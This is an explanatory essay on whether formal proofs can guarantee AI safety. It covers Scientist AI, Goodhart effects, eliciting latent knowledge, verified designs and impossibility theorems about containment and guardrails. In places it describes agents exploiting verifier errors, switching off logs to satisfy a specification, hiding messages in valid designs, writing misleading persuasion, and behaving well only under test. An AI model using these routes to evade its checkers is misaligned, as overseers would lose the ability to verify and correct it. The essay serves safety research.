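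In the formal version, training must treat alike any two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast can shift the chance of "up" anywhere between 25% and 75%. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because by symmetry it would have to steer towards −5 as well. It could still steer towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The rule's protection in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper does not analyse.

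### One argument for accuracy, another for safety

The accuracy argument is that, with enough computing power, the predictor will come close to the posterior on almost all the questions people ask. It would then seldom assign high confidence where the posterior does not. The proof of this second claim is short because the paper assumes the convergence. It also assumes that the data are informative, that the predictor interprets questions as intended, and that at least one causal model it can express is exactly right, which is the realizability assumption again. Bengio and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out that language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model.

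A predictor that accurately matches the posterior can still underestimate a new danger, because the posterior may rate that danger as unlikely if the data contain no trace of it. The guardrail in this design estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. It uses the posterior's average estimate, not that of a cautious theory. Turning that average into an upper bound on the true chance of harm would still require dividing it by δ times the true theory's prior.

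The safety argument concerns imperfect predictors. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, as judged by the posterior. The main theorem covers every step of training:

> chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper sorts randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most their product, one in a billion. The proof is simple algebra, so the usefulness of the bound depends on whether R and C are small.

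Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of comparable predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. They also argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors.

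The paper offers the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. Like Ana's two monitors, a predictor can make many errors for one reason. If one in 1,000 comparable predictors had learned that flattery is harmless, and the chatbot did its damage through flattery, about one in 1,000 could make all 10,000 errors. The paper accepts that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argues that it must be rare because it would conflict with other evidence in the data. That is plausible for flattery, which many people have written about, but less so for a harm that few have described.

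Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. Sampling random networks wouldn't help much either, because almost all of them predict badly, and the relevant share is among those that predict well. For readers who doubt the assumption about C, Bengio and colleagues offer the weaker result that the predictor's risk approaches the posterior's as the predictor approaches the posterior. This requires the posterior's own guarded answers to be safe as a whole. They may not be, even if each answer passes the guardrail, because many small risks can add up.

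The paper excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and data or priors designed to cause harm. It also excludes prompts written to fool the predictor, interactions between predictors, and agents built on a predictor. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents, is only a partly solved problem.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

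Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, thought the biggest practical objection was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replied, before the 2026 paper was released, that an agent could have the same kind of guarantee. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose accordingly. The published theorem doesn't cover such agents, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as current research.

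The proposed agent depends on training two parts together in the same neural network: one that chooses actions and a guardrail that estimates harm. Bengio argues that developers could then keep the agent away from actions whose risk the guardrail is unsure about. He calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because an agent trained separately against a guardrail will eventually find its mistakes. This problem affects LawZero's near-term plan to place the predictor as a guardrail in front of other companies' agents, because LawZero would not control how those agents were trained. The guardrail could still stop many harmful actions, but without joint training it would be vulnerable to an agent that had learned its weaknesses.

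*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method has practical and theoretical gaps. Other critics of the earlier proposal objected that a predictor that ignored the effects of its own answers would be less accurate. The 2026 design meets this objection by predicting what would happen if the system released a given answer, and searching for an answer that remains correct after its release.

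Sometimes several different forecasts could each prove right if announced. If the system announces a 10% chance that a bank will fail, depositors may stay calm and the forecast may be right. If it announces 90%, they may withdraw their money and make that forecast right too. The choice of forecast therefore partly decides whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to separate software with explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The neural network then doesn't make the choice, but someone still has to write the rules.

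Wiblin also doubted that a predictor whose verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences would learn to judge claims about psychology or politics. Bengio expects that it would fail by being unsure, which would make the guardrail more cautious. The exact posterior should be unsure when there is little evidence, but a neural network that only approximates it could be confidently wrong on unfamiliar questions.

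The 2026 paper contains no experiments with a trained predictor. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with conventional models of the same size trained on the same data. It also wants to retrain larger existing models with the new objective. This costs much less but, as Bengio acknowledges, loses the mathematical guarantee. Either experiment could show whether the method reduces deception in practice, but not how rare dangerous predictors are among accurate ones.

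## How guarantees fail when the system is more capable than its checkers

People choose the assumptions behind a guarantee and check them as well as they can. An AI system that makes plans can find a possibility its checkers missed and make an assumption false by acting on it. The proof remains valid, but it no longer applies to the system.

An agent can defeat a verifier without malice, just by searching for good plans. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one plan in 10,000 because its world model is wrong about that plan. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that considers 100,000 will typically find about ten. If the second agent picks the approved plan that needs the fewest resources, and the misjudged plans need fewer because they skip a precaution, it will usually pick one of them. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases,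 and the second agent is more dangerous only because it searches more.

### Effects missing from the model

The proof about Ana's gate assumes that nobody has mounted another folder inside scratch. An administrator can check this, but if Ana lets her agent set up its own workspace, the agent might later mount a folder there, perhaps because a tool's instructions recommend it. The gate could then delete files stored elsewhere, even though the administrator's check was correct when it was made.

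Sometimes a proof's assumptions leave out an effect that nobody knows about. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to write by reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip many thousands of times. Proofs that an operating system keeps programs apart had assumed that memory holds whatever a program last wrote there. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a more capable system that corrupts a computer's memory through physical principles people don't understand, under conditions that look harmless to them.

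Using AI can also change the world that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. In a mild example they give, people who get used to driverless cars may start to drive more aggressively around them, so safety figures from earlier tests may no longer hold.

The best response is to over-approximate what can happen and keep the system in conditions where the model is known to hold. For example, engineers could assume that any bit of memory may flip for any reason, up to a certain rate, and design the computer to correct the errors. With a high enough assumed rate, this design would have covered the 2014 attack before anyone discovered it.

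However, an over-approximation covers unknown values of the variables in a model, not variables that the model leaves out. For example, a robot arm that is bolted to the floor and can reach 1.2 metres could still hurt someone standing 3 metres away by throwing a box. An engineer might miss this if the model includes every way the arm can move but not the objects it could throw.

Restricting the system's outputs is more reliable. If an agent can only make ten yes-or-no choices, it has 1,024 options, and people can test every one. A superintelligence would have no more options than a simple program. But if the agent can write a message of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, it has about 10^1,477 options, and its checkers have to rely on a model of what messages do.

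### Targets that leave something out

An accurate world model doesn't help if the specification omits something people want. People tend to specify a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and because resources are limited, 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser's target is x alone. Suppose it starts from x = y = 3 and reduces y only when it has to:

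| Stage | x (proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading y for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trading y for x | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Maximum of x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy x and the true value y rise together. After that, every gain in x lowers y, and the last 0.25 of x reduces y by 2 units. A proof would not prevent this. In this example, a guarantee that x will be at least 4.2 also guarantees that y will be at most 0.70. A guarantee that x will be at least 3.5 allows a good outcome, with y as high as 3.1, but it doesn't rule out y = 0.

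*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an AI maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if maximising the proxy leads to a final state, every attribute the proxy omits has its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the proxy wouldn't yet be at its maximum.

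This need not be bad, because the omitted attributes may hardly matter. Their second theorem gives an exact condition for harm: for every level of value, however low, the states that resources allow and that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded region. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value down to any given level or below. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

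One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 units of each. If no attribute can fall below zero, an optimiser that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14. In the researchers' simulations, the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the optimiser maximised.

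Neth has two objections to the second theorem. First, it predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, an optimiser that starts from x = y = 2 ends at 4.25, slightly better than the 4 it started with. Second, the theorem's condition excludes any scale of value that has a lowest point, although a proxy can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy must then make things worse. This is a better account of the danger, but it doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

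Whether pushing a proxy too far is useless or harmful also depends on the tail of the proxy's error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where they call the useless case the weak form of the law and the harmful case the strong form.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the error in a measure is independent of the goal. It treats the measure as the goal plus an error, and looks at the average value of the goal among outcomes that score above a rising threshold. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the average keeps rising. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, about 80% of each extra point of score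 comes from the goal. In another case, very large errors are much more common and occur mostly when the goal is low, and the average falls towards the goal's minimum. With one choice of numbers, the goal averages 1 over all outcomes but only about 0.0001 among outcomes that score above 100. A system that can edit the records people use to score it is closer to this second case, because it can make the error arbitrarily large.

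The natural response is to give the system limited goals instead of something to maximise. David Dalrymple has recommended specifying the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, instead of everything people value. This removes the pressure towards extremes, but a system can still reach a modest target in the wrong way. If Ana specifies that her log must record at most one lost file a year, an agent can satisfy the specification by switching off the log.

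Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. In the first, the system keeps every attribute the proxy omits constant, so gains in a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. In the second, people keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that people would have to measure what they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring, and suggests a weaker rule, which is to stop optimising when things get worse. But people can follow that rule only if they notice the decline, and a more capable system might do damage that they can't see.

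### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

A system that can predict the results of its plans may internally represent any damage they would cause, so people could try asking it about that damage. Getting a truthful answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues described in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond. A trained predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best. In some sequences the diamond stays safe. In others, someone swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video looks the same. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap or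 the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

Developers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases easy enough for people to be sure of the answer. For simplicity, the report assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayesian network, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

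Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator computes the people's variables from the predictor's, for example by finding the points that contain the diamond and checking whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
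|---|---|---|---|
| Training: guards stop the robber | In the room | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the robber takes it in full view | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| Use: nobody could detect the tampering | Gone | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so their scores can't be used to pick out the truthful one. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistake. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses a similar problem, because all the evidence people can collect also fits a model that always behaves well.

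To prove that the diamond stays in the vault, a verifier needs to know which variables in the world model represent the diamond's location. If developers use a trained reporter to identify those variables, and the reporter is a human simulator, the verifier will prove only that people will believe the diamond is there. That would also be true of a plan to replace the diamond with a perfect fake.

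Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions by looking for any case in which each would fail:

- **Better labels.** One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the results. A reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would catch every trick that a person could devise. It would still miss the attack on the computer's memory, which depends on physics missing from the people's network.
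- **Better-informed people.** AI assistants could teach people the missing science, perhaps through methods such as debate. But discovering and explaining that science might take much more computing power than training the predictor did.
- **Simpler reporters.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, so a penalty for complexity might rule it out. But if the predictor's network is large and strange enough, the direct translator could be even more complex.

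This worst-case argument shows that good training results don't rule out a human simulator, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. More recent proposals try to make that outcome less likely. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers train a language model under a range of oversight levels, from less to more reliable, so that they can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. No one can supply an ideal evaluator's judgements for training, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the oversight levels it was trained on. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) offers only a partial solution, a predictor that may withhold what it knows but should not lie when it is confident. He can't completely rule out that the meanings of the predictor's variables will drift.

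### When concepts translate

This problem stems from ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts an AI system uses to model the world and the concepts people use to state what they want. A system might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict how a society will change without representing any individual. A direct translator can exist only if people's concepts can be worked out from the system's.

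Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a translation must exist. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, such as the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
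2. In each model, the latent explains everything that connects the observations. In other words, once the latent is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. This is called mediation.

Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses. The theorem shows that she can have this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that she could work it out from either observation alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called natural. The temperature of the gas is at least approximately natural, because either region is enough to measure it, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other.

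Temperature is information that both regions contain, and everything that connects the regions passes through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain the temperature too. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent. Either choice satisfies mediation, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from either region.

The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, and ask whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

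If people are Alice and the AI system is Bob, the theorem gives conditions under which a direct translator exists. It doesn't help developers find one or distinguish it from a human simulator. The researchers acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The vault also shows how the conditions can fail. If a fake diamond looks and weighs the same as the real one, neither the camera nor scales can tell them apart, so "the diamond is genuine" is not a natural latent over those two observations. The two halves of the stone would be better observations, because either half is enough to tell diamond from glass. But if the system knows about a planned swap and people don't, the system and the people will disagree about what an examination of the stone would find. Agreement about the observations is therefore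 likely to fail when the system knows more than its checkers.

There is good evidence that the concepts of people and AI systems often match. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and that different networks seem to develop similar representations. This makes a mismatch over ordinary objects such as diamonds less likely. The evidence is weaker for concepts that no person has yet formed, which a system might use to plan an unexpected attack.

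People could avoid the translation problem by writing the world model themselves, in their own concepts. The verifier would then never need to read the system's internal variables. But a model written entirely in human concepts can't include the unknown memory attack, so the problem of missing effects returns.

### Checking only the proof

The strongest reply to all three problems is to treat the AI system as untrusted and check only what it submits. The system submits a design, such as a program or a controller, with a proof that the design meets people's specification in their world model. People use the design only if a trusted checker accepts the proof. Dalrymple's version relies on requirements and scientific principles usually being much shorter than engineering blueprints, so people may be able to check them even when they can't follow the design.

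This arrangement works well for closed problems that people can specify completely. For example, Ana could ask for a faster version of her gate, with a proof that it accepts and refuses exactly the same requests as the old one and does nothing else. She wouldn't need to know how the system found the program or what its goals were.

Even here, a capable system might exploit a flaw in the checker, and a valid design can carry a hidden message. If 2^80 programs meet Ana's specification, the system's choice among them can encode 80 bits, enough for ten characters. Dalrymple suggests limiting the complexity of the plans people take from the system, which leaves less room for such messages.

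Requiring a system to prove its designs safe works less well when a design has to act in an open environment. Suppose Ana asks for a program that collects information from other people's websites. The system can prove that the program never crashes and never touches her private files. To prove that the program harms nobody else, the system would need a model of every server the program might contact, including any undiscovered bugs. A series of ordinary-looking requests might set off one of those bugs and destroy a stranger's data.

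Arguments addressed to people are even harder to verify. Suppose Ana's agent asks her to approve a deletion and writes that she hasn't opened 40 of the files for a year. A checker can confirm this from the computer's records, but the message may leave out that one of the files is the only copy of her tax records. To prove that the message isn't misleading, the system would need a formal account of what Ana will conclude from it and whether she would be right. If the specification requires only that she approve, a persuasive but misleading message satisfies it.

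Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a large-scale version of this problem with Dalrymple in an online discussion. Dai's list of catastrophes included AI-driven persuasion so effective that it left everyone practically insane. Dai asked how anyone could check whether an AI system's argument was leading people to a wrong conclusion without first specifying human values or solving the philosophical question of what counts as good reasoning about them.

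Dalrymple answered that the plan would avoid the accidental form of this problem, because the only argument people would accept from a superintelligence is a proof that a particular controller meets their specification in their model. Earlier, while drafting the specification, they would debate what people should want, with help only from AI systems no smarter than humans. The world model would make few assumptions about how people behave, and the scoring rule would penalise plans that moved the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. Dalrymple expected this to steer the search away from propaganda, but acknowledged that someone could deliberately misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how human brains respond to language.

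Dai doubted that the scoring rule could work. Any useful action has countless side effects on the future. The rule would have to allow these side effects while forbidding manipulation, and Dalrymple had not defined the difference.

Dalrymple's answer protects the people who check the proofs, because they never have to judge a superintelligence's rhetoric, but it doesn't show that a system can safely produce text for others to read. If the world model allows readers to respond in any way, the verifier will reject every message. If the model predicts their responses in detail, the system can search for messages that exploit them, and the specification has to define which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable. Dalrymple agreed that even the absence of a catastrophe would be hard to specify, and at the time gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working soon enough.

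## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Dai and Dalrymple argued about whether one plan would work. Some researchers make a stronger claim, that no method can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently general AI system. They base this claim on theorems, mostly from the 1930s to the 1950s, about the limits of programs and proofs. Nobody disputes the theorems, but it is much less clear that they apply to the guarantees engineers need.

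### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. Either prediction would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

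In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. For example, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a forbidden command. Let B be a program that does. Given a program T and an input I, we could build a new program that first runs T on I without showing the results, and then does what B does. The new program outputs a forbidden command if T stops, and outputs nothing if T never stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether T stops on I, which no program can do in every case, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property if we choose B so that exactly one of B and a program that runs forever without output has the property.

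Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them. Ana can similarly check that her gate contains only one delete instruction.

### Containing a superintelligence

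*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies these ideas to an AI system far more intelligent than any person. It divides containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. Control(R, D) lets R run if Harm returns no, and disables it otherwise.

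Alfonseca and colleagues use a program called HaltHarm to show that no function, Harm, can correctly decide whether any given program will harm people. HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world, and then calls a routine that harms people. It does harm exactly when T stops, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

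This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment. The control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and must allow it to act otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off would prevent all harm but would not count as containment. The theorem therefore rules out a strategy that stops every harmful run and allows every harmless one, but not a strategy that sometimes blocks harmless runs.

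Control also has to decide before the program runs, but a safeguard can act during the run. For HaltHarm, a monitor could refuse the call to the harmful routine when the program makes it, without predicting whether T will stop. Ana's gate works this way. No program can determine in general whether an agent will ever request a deletion outside scratch, but the gate only has to recognise such a request when it arrives. Real harm is seldom a single labelled instruction, so recognising it may be very hard. That difficulty comes from the specification and the world model, and would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

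Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the limits of prediction with busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would either stop or run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No single method can settle machines of every size, but that did not rule out a proof covering all the five-state machines.

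### Programs that come with proofs

The standard reply to Rice's theorem is that designers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can require every program to come with a proof of its safety:

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe, but a checker can correctly decide, given any program and any proposed proof, whether the proof shows that the program is safe.

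A proof checker only has to inspect a finite list of steps, so it always finishes. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) suggest building AI systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so a network with finitely many layers always stops.

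*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint, describes a filter that works with any model that always stops. A judge program checks each output, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a default output that the judge accepts. Every output that leaves the system therefore passes the judge's check, even if nobody understands the model.

The most basic drawback of accepting only programs that have been proved safe is that designers have to reject some safe ones. Suppose every program that never outputs a forbidden command could be proved safe in some fixed proof system. A computer could then run two searches side by side, one through all possible proofs of safety and the other through the program's behaviour on every input. One search would eventually find either a proof or a forbidden command, so the computer could decide safety for every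 program. Rice's theorem rules this out, so some safe programs must lack proofs. The theorem doesn't show how many of them are useful. In practice, designers have to reject far more programs because nobody can find a proof for them, including all of today's large neural networks.

Designers also have to limit how long a system runs. An agent can run forever even if its language model always stops, because the agent can keep calling the model in a loop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps, and they acknowledge that this reduces what it can do over long periods.

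A check that is possible in theory may still take too long. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a computer with finite memory, but such a computer can have too many states to examine. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2^80 states, with only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each final state by hand. Someone still has to write the judge program, which brings back the specification problem.

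Alfonseca and colleagues argued in advance against relying on restricted classes of programs. They said that developers will write a superintelligence in a language that can express any computation, and that its input will be the state of the world. The point about language is weak, because C can express any computation and the formally verified seL4 kernel is written in C. A proof has to cover only one program, not every program that could be written in the same language. The point about input is stronger, since a proof about effects on the world needs a world model.

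Gumbau Mezquita objects that proofs of this kind cover only one fixed system at a time, while an advanced AI system might modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system certified as safe will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

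This is true if one algorithm has to handle every system and every possible modification. But Ana can replace the model behind her agent every week and keep the same gate. The agent's behaviour will change, but the theorem about deletions will still hold. A developer could also require a new proof for each new version. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods and reasonably describes each as giving up generality, speed or exactness.

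### Never making a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define these terms strictly:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

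Suppose the system, A, answers questions about whether programs stop. Someone gives it this program:

```
puzzle:
    ask A whether puzzle always stops
    if A answers "yes": run forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If A answered "yes", the program would run forever and the answer would be false, so a safe system never answers "yes". As long as A gives some answer, the program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same argument. People can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI. The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or never answer.

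The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on an unusually strong definition of AGI. A system that outperformed people at everything else would fail the definition because of one puzzle about its own answers. People fail similar tests. If someone asks Ana "Will your answer to this question be something other than 'yes'?", she can't truthfully answer "yes" or "no". If she says she doesn't know, everyone else can see that the correct answer was "yes". The human proof about the puzzle program also shows only that the program stops if A is safe. If its designers let it give conditional answers, A could make the same claim without any risk of being wrong.

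The definition of safety is strict too, but relaxing it doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system whose probabilities may be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. If this system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system always abstains. A time limit doesn't help either. For any T, there is a program that provably does not stop within T steps, but a safe system has to answer "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for almost T steps.

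The result means that a real verifier must sometimes abstain, even on questions that look easy. This matters little if the questions are about programs designed to contradict the verifier, because Ana can refuse to install them. The theorem's definition of safety also does not cover harm. A system that accurately explained how to make a nerve agent would be safe by this definition, though Panigrahy and Sharan note that real deployments can use other definitions.

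### An argument from complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them.

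Hasan encodes each interaction with an AI system as one string, x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. The theorem shows that if a fixed formal theory proves only true statements, then for any large enough n it can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

For example, suppose the theory proved that some x complies and has a complexity above one million bits. A program could go through every proof in order until it found such a proof, and then print x. If this program were 10,000 bits long, the complexity of x would be at most 10,000 bits, so the theory would have proved something false. This is a version of an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

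Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow. The theorem rules out proving both that a case is compliant and that its complexity exceeds the threshold. The obstacle is proving the complexity, and a verifier only has to prove compliance. Suppose the warehouse robot must stand still whenever anything is within 1.9 metres, and its sensor log contains a million bits of random noise. A checker can compare each distance with the robot's speed and confirm that the robot complied, without proving anything about the log's complexity.

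If a computer can check every case against a policy, the record of each check that passes is a proof of compliance. For some policies, such as a rule that any program the system writes must run forever, no computer can do this. Because of the halting problem, some cases that comply with these policies have no proof, but this limit applies only to policies of this kind.

The gap is therefore in the reasoning, not in an overly strict definition of safety. Hasan's recommendation that AI systems attach a proof to each output is good advice. But Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof that the fixed theory accepts, so if the corollary were right, the most complex compliant outputs would have no such proof to attach.

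### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, the proof shows that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the result in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and a December 2025 preprint contains the details.

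In the preprint, Vassilev calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones, and secure if attackers can't change this. A policy defines which prompts are unacceptable, and guardrails are the filters and other controls that enforce it. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because an attacker can make any of them longer by adding harmless text about the weather. The proof then uses Chaitin's argument again. For a large enough n, no checker can prove that a particular blocked prompt can only be printed by programs longer than n bits, although this is true of infinitely many of them.

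Vassilev's proof doesn't support the paper's inference that some prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't prove concerns how short a program can print the prompt, not whether the guardrails block it. The proof even starts from prompts that the policy blocks. A filter that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample to the general claim, and a service that answers only twenty approved questions is a more useful one. The preprint's version for prompts of limited length has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to prove is false, so failing to prove it isn't a limitation.

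Rice's theorem does imply a weaker claim. If users can submit any program for the AI system to run, no filter can block all the harmful programs and allow all the harmless ones. This result depends on the strong requirement that the filter never block a harmless program. Companies that sell chatbots face a trade-off because they want to refuse very little, but they can choose to refuse more.

Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. There are good reasons for this that don't depend on the proof. Attackers keep finding prompts that work, and language is ambiguous. For example, a request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

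### Approving updates automatically

AI systems now propose changes to their own code and instructions, and often another program decides whether to accept them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no reviewing program that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof uses an update that runs the reviewer on the update's own code, then performs badly if the reviewer accepts it and well if the reviewer rejects it. The paper also formalises its main theorems in Lean.

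A reviewer that makes random choices faces the same limit if it must judge every update correctly with probability at least two thirds. Keeping the reviewer's code secret makes the troublesome update harder to construct, but the update still exists. The theorems don't cover a reviewer that consults a person.

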